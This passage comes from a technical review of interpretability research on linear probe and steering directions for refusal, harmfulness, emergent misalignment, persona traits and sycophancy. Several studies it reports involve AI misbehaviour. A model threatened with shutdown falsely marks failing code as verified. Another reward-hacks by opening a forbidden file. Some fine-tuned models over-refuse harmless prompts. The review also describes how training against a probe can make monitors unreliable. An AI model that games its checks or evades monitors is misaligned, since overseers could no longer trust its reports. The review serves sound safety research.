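Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. Geometry alone would give about 0.71, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change √2 times as large as adding the perpendicular one. So this ratio doesn't show that the model ignores perpendicular directions.

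Their estimate that about 90% of dimensions are inert has a similar problem. It is based on directions along which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, and a direction without variation may be dormant, like the second value in the toy network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that these directions don't affect the output.

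Their general warning still holds, since successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the model's unique representation of a trait. Steering can still work, as they say themselves, and the model may still have a direction for the concept. The difference of means, Δμ, also isn't arbitrary. Adding v₀ to it might not change the steering effect, but only Δμ describes how the average activation differs between the two sets of texts.

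### Ablation tests on safety behaviors

In 2026, two independent researchers posted small studies that tested probe directions for unwanted behaviors. Neither study has been peer reviewed, and a forum's automatic filter rejected one under a rule against AI-assisted writing.

One researcher proposed adding an ablation test to the usual checks of detection and steering. The study covered refusal and sycophancy in four model families, and compared Δμ with logistic regression. The post reports that steering worked in every case, but ablation often didn't:

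| Model and behavior | Did ablating Δμ reduce it? | Did ablating the logistic regression direction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, it rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | Not at three of four training checkpoints |

The worked example would predict the sycophancy result, but the Gemma result shows that Δμ isn't always the better choice. The researcher suspected that Δμ had picked up a feature correlated with the labels, such as prompt style. Removing the direction of greatest variation within the classes before computing Δμ changed the Gemma result from a 3-point rise to a 17-point fall.

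The proposed check computes Δμ with and without this correction and uses the uncorrected version if the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.80. It then ablates the chosen direction and raises an alarm if the behavior doesn't clearly change. In 22 test cases, the check found a working direction in 17 and raised an alarm in the other five. The researcher chose the cutoff using these same cases, so the check's accuracy on new cases is unknown.

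An alarm also doesn't prove that no direction at that layer controls the behavior. The check tests only one direction, and other parts of the model may compensate. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers ablate another component.

The other study tested cheating in Gemma-2-2B. In the scenario, the model had failed a coding test seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. It could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified, and it did so in 26% of runs. Steering it toward "calm and confident" raised the rate to 44%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 4%.

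The researcher also trained probes to predict cheating from the model's responses and subtracted their directions while the model was writing. On average, cheating stayed about the same according to one language model judge but fell by 9 points according to another, mostly because of one condition. The two judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. Each condition had only 30 to 50 runs, so the study could have missed an effect of 20 points in any one of them.

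The researcher concluded that adding steering vectors works but suppressing probe directions doesn't. However, the experiment added emotion directions and suppressed probe directions, so it can't show whether the choice of direction or the type of intervention made the difference. Pushing against a direction can work, since steering negatively along another direction, computed from stories about authorized and unauthorized actions, reduced cheating by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine conditions. A related set of probes, which read the activations before the model began its answer, had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 within a condition but performed close to chance on conditions left out of training. If the suppressed probes had also learned cues specific to each condition, suppressing their directions would have had little effect on cheating. Adding the probe directions and suppressing the emotion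 directions would show which explanation is right.

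## Which safety claims based on the geometry of directions hold up?

Researchers have used directions for refusal, harmfulness and misalignment to draw conclusions about how models organize their safety behavior. These conclusions hold up best when steering or ablation experiments support them. These experiments show that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. Cosines between directions are much weaker evidence, because they can also result from the harmless texts, token positions and formats that researchers choose.

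### One refusal direction or many

The best-known claim comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues. They computed the difference of means, Δμ, between activations on harmful and harmless instructions in each chat model they tested. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions, and ablating it made them refuse fewer harmful ones. They concluded that this direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

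More than one direction can pass both the ablation test and the addition test. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates is above 3. Harmless prompts have the activation (0, 0) and harmful prompts have (2, 2), so the difference in means, Δμ, points along (1, 1). Ablating Δμ stops the refusals, and adding enough of it causes them. But ablating (1, 0) also stops them, because the sum falls from 4 to 2, and adding 4 times (1, 0) to a harmless prompt causes a refusal. The direction (0, 1) and every direction between it and (1, 0) also pass both tests.

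These directions form a cone, which is the set of all weighted sums of some starting vectors in which no weight is negative. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such cones in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained directions to control refusal while leaving the answers to harmless prompts unchanged, rather than computing the directions from averages. They tested 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model family. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well, especially in smaller models.

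The cones show that more than one direction controls refusal. But a five-dimensional cone doesn't show that a model has five ways of deciding to refuse, since the model in the example has a two-dimensional cone even though it computes a single score, the sum.

### Perpendicular directions that interact

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether perpendicular refusal directions work independently. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to Δμ, ablated each of the two separately, and measured the cosine between the activations and the direction they had not ablated. Ablating either direction lowered the activations' cosine with the other in later layers.

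This can happen because later layers compute new values from what the ablation leaves. Suppose a layer adds the first coordinate to the second, so an activation of (2, 1) normally becomes (2, 3). If researchers ablate the first coordinate beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1), and the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 3, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

The team therefore proposed a stricter definition of independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer examined. When they trained directions to meet this condition, they still found several that affected refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating several of these together had a larger effect than ablating one. Combining difference-of-means directions from several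 layers did not increase the effect.

This result comes from interventions, so it is better evidence than any angle that refusal has several components. The components may still contribute to a single decision. In the example with the sum, each coordinate could carry separate evidence of harm, and ablating both would lower the sum more than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the directions on the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

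A direction trained to change the output may also act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use (see the previous section). The researchers optimized text that, when added to a prompt, reduced the component along one of the independent directions. Inputs can therefore move activations along that direction, but this doesn't show that ordinary prompts do. Researchers could tell whether the model normally uses the direction by measuring how much the component varies among ordinary prompts, and whether it predicts refusal when the other components stay the same.

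Different probe directions are not by themselves evidence of a cone. One researcher trained refusal probes with different random seeds and found that the cosine similarities between them were lower than expected. The researcher attributed this largely to the data, about 120 examples mostly about cybersecurity.

Training on only 120 examples would be enough to cause the divergence in an ordinary linear probe. Without a penalty, gradient descent changes the probe's weight vector only by adding multiples of the training activations. With 4,096 coordinates, the weights therefore keep their random starting values in a subspace of at least 3,976 dimensions. The Mahalanobis cosine of two such probes on new prompts would show whether they still score texts alike.

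### Refusals for different reasons

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed Δμ for 11 categories of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and crime, while others covered requests that a model can't carry out or that lack necessary information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

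A cosine of 0.5 is hard to interpret here, because most of the directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose two refusal categories have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless prompts have an average of (0, 0, 1). The two category averages are orthogonal, but their differences from the harmless average, (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), have a cosine of 0.5. Comparing each category with its own set of harmless prompts on the same topics would largely remove this effect.

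Steering along almost any of the directions made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control knob. But their main comparison can't reveal much difference between the directions, because the steering was so strong that the models refused nearly everything. With every direction, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Better evidence for a shared effect is that the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths. The one clear exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both rates near 50%, where they had been without steering.

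The directions did change how the models refused. For example, the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human, and the one derived from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

Ablation produced larger differences. The team tested each direction on refused prompts from all the categories. Ablating a single category's direction removed fewer than 40% of the refusals in 30 of 33 cases, while ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%. Mixing the categories probably strengthened what they share, as averaging four probes did in the experiments on conflicting instructions.

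Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features was active across the refusal categories, and many others were specific to one or a few. Together, the results support a shared component and additional components for particular kinds of refusal, neither of which the cosines alone would have established.

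### Harmfulness and refusal

In the usual datasets, models refuse most of the harmful prompts and answer most of the harmless ones. A direction that separates the two groups could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

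Chat models receive a few formatting tokens after the user's instruction, before they begin to answer. The team computed one Δμ at the last token of the instruction, which they called the harmfulness direction, and another at the last formatting token, which they called the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two was only about 0.1.

This cosine is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts. Both directions came mainly from comparing harmful prompts that the models refused with harmless prompts that they accepted, so the labels for harmfulness and refusal were almost the same. The directions differed mainly in the token position they were taken from, which can change a direction even for a single concept.

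Prompts that broke the usual pattern gave better evidence. At the last token of the instruction, harmful prompts the model accepted were mostly closer to other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last formatting token, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them.

Zhao and colleagues then designed a steering test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table summarizes the results for Qwen2, which were similar in the other models:

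| Prompt | Steering | Usual answer without steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Toward harmfulness | "No" | More "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Toward refusal | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | "Certainly" | More "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | "Certainly" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The test is strong evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. "No" resembles a refusal and "Certainly" resembles agreement, so the refusal direction could push the model toward "No" regardless of its judgment. Consistent with this, steering away from refusal tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless prompts. Neutral answers such as A and B would make a cleaner test.

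If a model recognizes harm separately from deciding to refuse, harmful prompts should be detectable from its activations even when it accepts them. One detector compares a prompt's activations with the average harmful and harmless activations across all layers. It caught 94% of accepted harmful prompts in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. It did better on harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, classifying 78.5% to 100% of them correctly. The evidence for separate representations is therefore stronger for unnecessary refusals than for accepted harmful prompts.

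Comparing harmful and harmless prompts, both refused and accepted, at the same token would test the geometric claim directly. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts that the model refused would estimate harmfulness with refusal held constant, and the difference between refused and accepted harmful prompts would estimate refusal. If these two directions also had a low cosine, token position could not explain it.

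### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Harmfulness may have many parts. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned from 10 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The probes read the outputs of the attention components at every token.

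Average accuracy was 90% on held-out data of the same kind and 65% on new datasets. The 90% figure is uncertain because each probe's test set was a tenth of the data from only 20 prompts.

The 55 directions were almost the same. Shah and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the total squared length of a set of vectors. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of that total. If all the weight vectors had the same length and every pair had the same cosine, a 95% share would mean a cosine of about 0.95.

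The team concluded that harmfulness occupies a very low-dimensional subspace. But the probes may all have learned the same difference between two datasets. Suppose every prompt in the harmful dataset differs from Alpaca by 4.4 along one direction because of its style, and each kind of harm adds 1 along a direction of its own. The cosine between any two categories' directions would then be

4.4²/(4.4² + 1²) ≈ 0.95

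even though the harms themselves have nothing in common. The drop in accuracy on new datasets fits this explanation. Probes trained to distinguish each kind of harm from the other 54 would show how much the categories differ once the contrast with Alpaca is gone.

Zhao and colleagues used the same set of harmful questions and found more variation between categories. They computed differences of means at a single token, and their direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. The number of harm directions seems to depend partly on how researchers estimate them. Zhao and colleagues' refusal directions were very similar across these categories, unlike those of Joad and colleagues, who had also included refusals unrelated to safety.

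Shah and colleagues next ablated each probe's direction and trained new probes, which were still accurate. They suggest that the subcategories may be represented nonlinearly. But the new probes were also linear, so the ablation must have left linear information behind, as ablating a probe direction often does.

The interventions did not establish what the shared direction represents. Ablating all 55 directions changed the number of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89 to 91, which could easily be chance. Subtracting the dominant direction while the model was running eliminated almost all harmful responses, with a small loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions. It also reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%.

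This shows that pushing activations along the line can make responses safer. But the direction from a singular value decomposition can point either way along its line. Unless researchers use the labels to choose its sign, subtracting it could push activations toward harmfulness or away from it. The sign matters because steering toward harmfulness caused refusals in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Researchers could determine the sign by checking whether the average score of harmful prompts rises or falls after steering.

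### Harm directions before training

An exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, shows how easily harmfulness directions can reflect wording. The study computed Δμ for seven kinds of harm at each of 39 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), using 1,000 harmful prompts per category and harmless prompts from Alpaca.

The AUROC on held-out prompts from the same datasets was already very high near initialization, before the model could have learned what harm is. Random layers preserve information about which words are in a prompt, so a probe can separate the datasets by vocabulary. After another language model reworded the test prompts, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to its maximum, which suggests that the rewording left other cues in place.

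The researchers got a clearer result on new datasets. They used the prompts from Wang and colleagues in which a model had replaced the harmful content but kept the structure. The AUROC was close to chance at the initial checkpoint and generally rose during training. The high early scores returned when paraphrasing changed the sentence structure of the harmless prompts. So sentence structure, as well as vocabulary, could make an untrained model look as if it represented harm.

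The cosines had the same problem. In the trained model, the directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and other non-violent crime formed a cluster, while privacy was further away. Some of this arrangement was already present at the first checkpoint, when the network was random, so that part can't be evidence of what the model has learned about harm. The cosines did change considerably early in training, however.

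Steering distinguished the checkpoints better. When the researchers added the directions to the final chat model, those from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect, while those from late checkpoints changed the refusal rate as expected. This is evidence of a learned connection between the later directions and refusal. The early directions could still have been meaningful at their own checkpoints and failed here because they didn't fit the final model's activations.

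Steering toward harm sometimes raised the refusal rate from 31% to nearly 100%, while steering away from it lowered the rate only modestly. This difference fits Zhao and colleagues' view that harmfulness is one input to refusal, although the rate also had less room to fall than to rise.

These studies support the view that different harms share a component and also have separate ones. We still don't know how much of the shared component represents harm, because many of the comparisons take their harmless prompts from Alpaca. Harmless prompts that match each category of harm in topic, wording and structure would give a better estimate.

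### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. If every such model changed along the same direction, a single monitor might detect all of them.

The main evidence for a shared direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025), who computed differences of means in models trained on different harmful datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the cosines between these differences were above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all these models started from the same released checkpoint. The result therefore shows that the directions agree across training datasets, but not that they agree across independently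 trained models. Soligo and colleagues also cautioned that one effective direction doesn't rule out a representation with more dimensions.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data in Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. They also rewrote some of the datasets, for example turning medical advice into Python functions that returned the same advice:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine across layers |
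|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Medical advice was more similar to opinions about music in the same chat format than to the same medical content written as code. The high cosines in the earlier work may therefore partly reflect a shared format, since all of its datasets consisted of questions and advice.

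Sampling error could also explain some of the low cosines. Changing the format of the training data roughly halved the rate of misaligned responses on average, which left fewer of them for estimating Δμ. Estimating Δμ separately from two halves of one model's responses, then taking the cosine between the estimates, would show the highest cosine to expect between models.

An ablation experiment gave stronger evidence against a universal direction. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced that rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

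This result shows that the two directions aren't interchangeable. It doesn't establish two independent mechanisms, since ablating a direction unrelated to the medical model's misalignment should have left the rate about the same. The insecure-code direction may carry something that normally restrains harmful answers, or the increase may be a side effect of removing any direction along which activations vary a lot. Ablating a random direction with similar variance would help distinguish these explanations.

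Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment depends mainly on how close a prompt is to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the further a prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for training prompts, the less harmful the answers were after training (average rank correlation −0.73). A direction fitted to predict the harmfulness of answers predicted the effects of small wording changes better than Δμ did. Both results are about prediction, so they don't show which directions cause the harmful answers.

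Models may share components even when their average directions differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for attention heads associated with misalignment in separately fine-tuned models. At three shared locations, activations from one model could partly replace those from another. But the test used fixed responses, so it doesn't show how much the replacement would change what the models write on their own.

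A forum analysis compared directions from six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions from two medical models trained by different groups had a cosine of 0.85, which suggests that training on similar data gives reproducible results. The medical directions had slightly negative cosines with those from models trained on profanity or malicious responses, and the analysis concluded that the mechanisms were independent.

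The steering results don't support full independence. Directions from the group that trained the profanity and malicious models achieved 57% to 64% of the expected effect in another group's models, while that group's directions achieved 12% to 15% in the first group's models. As with the sentiment directions imported into Gemma, directions with a low cosine could still share a substantial effect. The analysis also computed its directions from harmful and neutral prompts rather than from misaligned and aligned responses, so its cosines aren't directly comparable with those of Soligo and colleagues.

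The evidence so far supports a similar direction among models that start from the same checkpoint and learn from similarly formatted data. To test for anything more general, researchers would need to train models from several different starting points on the same content in several formats. In each model, they could then ablate its own direction, the other models' directions (converted where the starting points differ) and matched random directions, and measure the misaligned answers after each ablation. If ablating the other models' directions reduced misaligned answers about as much as ablating the model's own, and ablating random ones didn't, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism, regardless of the cosine similarity between the directions.

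## Does a probe direction stay valid when the model is trained further?

Further training can change how a model's weights encode a concept in its activations, so an old probe can lose accuracy even though the model still represents the concept. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Old probes for harmful requests ranked prompts almost as well after ordinary further training as before. Where an old probe failed, a new linear probe could usually detect the concept. Alarm thresholds were less stable than rankings.

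### How a fixed direction loses accuracy

Suppose a concept moves activations by (2, 0), both coordinates have independent noise of variance 1, and the probe is (1, 0). Further training then turns the shift toward the second coordinate without changing its length. The old probe picks up only the part that still lies along the first coordinate:

| Turn | New shift | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC |
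|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| 60° | (1, 1.73) | 0.760 | 0.921 |
| 90° | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.921 |

The angle alone doesn't determine how much worse the old probe works. If training keeps the original shift and adds an equal one in the second coordinate, the shift becomes (2, 2). The pattern direction turns by 45 degrees, but the old probe works as well as before.

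A probe can also fail when the pattern direction hasn't moved. If training removes the covariance that the noise-cancelling probe from the earlier example relies on, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.9994 to 0.853, below the 0.921 for the difference of means. A noise-cancelling probe therefore depends on more of the model staying the same than the difference of means does.

Thresholds are even more fragile. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on persona vectors, points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. Every score then changes by the same amount, w·b, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by 1 makes the same threshold flag about 9%.

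### Old probes on newer models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models (models before chat training). He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the same base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its larger model, R1. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, which matches harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words. He tested each probe on types of prompts it had not been trained on.

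| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled model: AUROC, turn | Chat model: AUROC, turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 35° | 0.872, 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 35° | 0.925, 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 31° | 0.926, 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 31° | 0.938, 17° |

The turn, which is the angle between the differences of means in the old and new models, did not predict the change in AUROC. If the turn were the only problem, the old probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe achieved on the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn was probably perpendicular to the probes' weights, as in the example with (2, 2). Directions for unrelated distinctions, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts, so the effect of distillation doesn't seem specific to harmfulness.

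The probes may still have lost some performance. The uncertainty ranges allow for a drop of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos considers these ranges too narrow. He also couldn't test models trained only by reinforcement learning, because the activations of the available ones had hardly changed.

On a second dataset, the old probes again had a similar AUROC on the distilled models, but they raised more false alarms. At the default threshold, they flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding requests on the base models, and between 38% and 68% on the distilled models. A developer who reuses a probe therefore needs to set its threshold again, even if the AUROC is unchanged.

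Fine-tuning can change what a model does without removing much of what a probe can find. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning made models worse at modeling stories with a plot twist. Probes still found other features of the stories about as well as in models without this fine-tuning, and a little retraining restored the ability.

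### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers also use them to track how fine-tuning changes a model's character, which only works if the direction keeps its meaning during training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to build one:

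1. Write one set of instructions that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets.
3. Have another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, and compute the difference of means between the two sets.

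To measure the trait in a new response, researchers average the activations over its tokens and compute the dot product with the persona vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses this projection to measure traits in strategic games. Researchers can also repeat the measurement with the same questions at each fine-tuning checkpoint. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that subtracting a persona vector after training could counter such a shift.

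Fine-tuning can change the projection onto a probe direction in two ways, because it changes both the model's answers and the activations the model computes for a given answer. Suppose the average projection is 1.0 when the original model processes its own answers, 1.6 when the original model processes the fine-tuned model's answers, and 2.4 when the fine-tuned model processes its own answers. The projection rises by 1.4 in total, with 0.6 coming from the change in text and 0.8 from the change in weights.

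The 0.6 is easier to interpret because both measurements come from the model researchers built the vector for. The 0.8 could mean that the trait has become stronger inside the model, but *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which uses a similar decomposition, warns that such differences can include changes in the representation's coordinates. A flat projection can also mislead. In that study, one fine-tuned model's sycophancy projection moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, but the same direction barely distinguished answers built around pushback from answers with none (AUROC 0.57). The small change is therefore weak evidence that the model's sycophancy stayed the same.

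Steering gives more direct evidence of stability. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors for four traits at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining could steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Vectors from later checkpoints had larger effects, and a vector for humor barely emerged by the end of pretraining. So an early vector can keep some of its steering effect even when the vector computed later for the same trait points in a very different direction, but this doesn't show that projections onto the early vector are comparable between checkpoints.

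Transfer between related models can even help find a direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) imported a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model to recover a trait direction that the standard procedure could not extract. The paper leaves open whether its wider map of how traits combine would still hold after fine-tuning.

### Limiting reliance and limiting expression

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire used directions during training to control what a model learns, then checked whether probes still worked. They distinguish what a model relies on from what it expresses. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but shouldn't rely on it to score the application. A chat model has to rely on recognizing harmfulness to refuse, but shouldn't express harmful content in its answers.

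Training can limit a model's reliance on a concept by adding to the loss the square of the change in the model's score when an activation moves along the concept's direction v. If the score is a weighted sum u·h, moving the activation by one unit along v changes it by u·v, so the penalty is proportional to (u·v)². Training can limit the model's expression of the concept by using a probe or a difference of means to score outputs for the concept, then lowering the reward for outputs that score highly.

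Their clearest test of reliance used pictures of land birds and water birds. In training, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test pictures showed each kind of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. When all the network's weights were trainable, ordinary training reached 51.6%, while training with the reliance penalties reached 93% to 97.7%.

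The seven penalties affected monitoring differently. Three kept the AUROC of the original background direction near 1, so the network still represented the background but had largely stopped using it. The most accurate penalties pushed that AUROC toward chance, and a new nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background. These penalties apparently removed the background from the last layer instead of only reducing the network's reliance on it.

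### Why the penalty uses the difference of means

To limit a model's reliance on a concept, a penalty must use the direction in which activations change with the concept. In the noise-cancelling example, the concept moves activations by (2, 0) and the probe direction is (1, −0.9). Suppose the model's score has weights u = (0.9, 1). A penalty along the probe direction would be zero, because 0.9 × 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0, but the concept still changes the score by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A penalty along the difference of means would penalize this reliance.

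Fel and colleagues kept a network's internal weights fixed and found that penalizing the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalizing the weights of a logistic regression trained on the same pictures gave about 80%.

They then tested a range of directions that maximize

R² × V^γ

Here R² is the squared correlation between the direction's score and the label, V is the variance of the activations along the direction, and γ sets how much weight V gets. The result is the linear discriminant at γ = 0 and the difference of means at γ = 1. As γ grows further, the result approaches the direction of greatest variance, even if that direction is unrelated to the concept. The linear discriminant had the lowest accuracy, at 61% to 63%. Accuracy was highest for γ between 1 and 2, so the difference of means was one of several directions that worked about equally well.

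Penalizing a single direction wasn't always enough. In chest X-rays, a classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to detect the drain that doctors use to treat the condition. When every training image of a collapsed lung also showed a drain, ordinary training reached 33% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 56% for training on balanced data. Penalizing eight directions worked better than penalizing one and matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. Drains vary in position and angle, which may explain why one direction missed part of the shortcut. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

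### Five levels of monitoring

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, warn that training a model against a probe can make that probe unreliable. Fel and colleagues therefore define five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original probe:

| Level | Monitor | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old probe, unchanged | The old weights no longer separate the texts, but new ones might |
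| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | No linear score that training could find separates them at this layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer may have lost the concept, or the probe may be too weak or have too little data |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is not readable there either, though an untested layer may still contain it |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The text may not reveal the concept to an outside reader |

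Success at the fifth level does not show that the trained model itself represents the concept, because another model does the reading.

In the bird network, after the researchers applied LEACE at a middle layer, the AUROC for classifying the background there was 0.44 with the old direction and 0.59 with a new linear probe, but still above 0.98 with a nonlinear probe. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. Someone who had tested only linear probes at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the network no longer encoded the background.

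### What the old and new probes could still detect

In the language-model experiments, new linear probes recovered the concept in most settings. The old probes held up better when their scores served only as a reward than when training also acted directly on the activations:

| Experiment | Measure | Old probe before | Old probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
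| Reward hacking, reward only | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Reward hacking, acting on activations | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, acting on activations | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5.

The sycophancy experiment trained OLMo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Such training normally makes the model more likely to give up a correct answer when a user objects, although a language model judge rated fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic. Penalizing reliance on a sycophancy direction kept this tendency close to its original level while preserving the benchmark gains. The penalty also worked in 13B and 32B models.

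The old direction's fall from 0.981 to 0.931 could matter for a monitor. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that flags 1% of the negative examples would catch about 73% of the sycophantic replies before training and 41% afterward. The new probe's perfect score is less impressive because the test replies came from a few templates, such as an apology for a mistake or a refusal to change the answer, which a probe could separate by wording.

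In the reward-hacking experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Lowering the reward for attempts with a high internal score almost stopped the model from opening the file, and it solved 96% to 98% of the problems without it. It may not have solved them all by reasoning about the given numbers, because the target was always the lowest number in a range stated in the prompt.

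To reduce harmfulness, the researchers trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed. They computed the reward from a difference of means in a frozen copy of the original model. Average harmfulness on a standard set of harmful requests, rated from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, while the old probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to about 0.84. As a side effect, the models refused 14% to 20% of harmless XSTest prompts.

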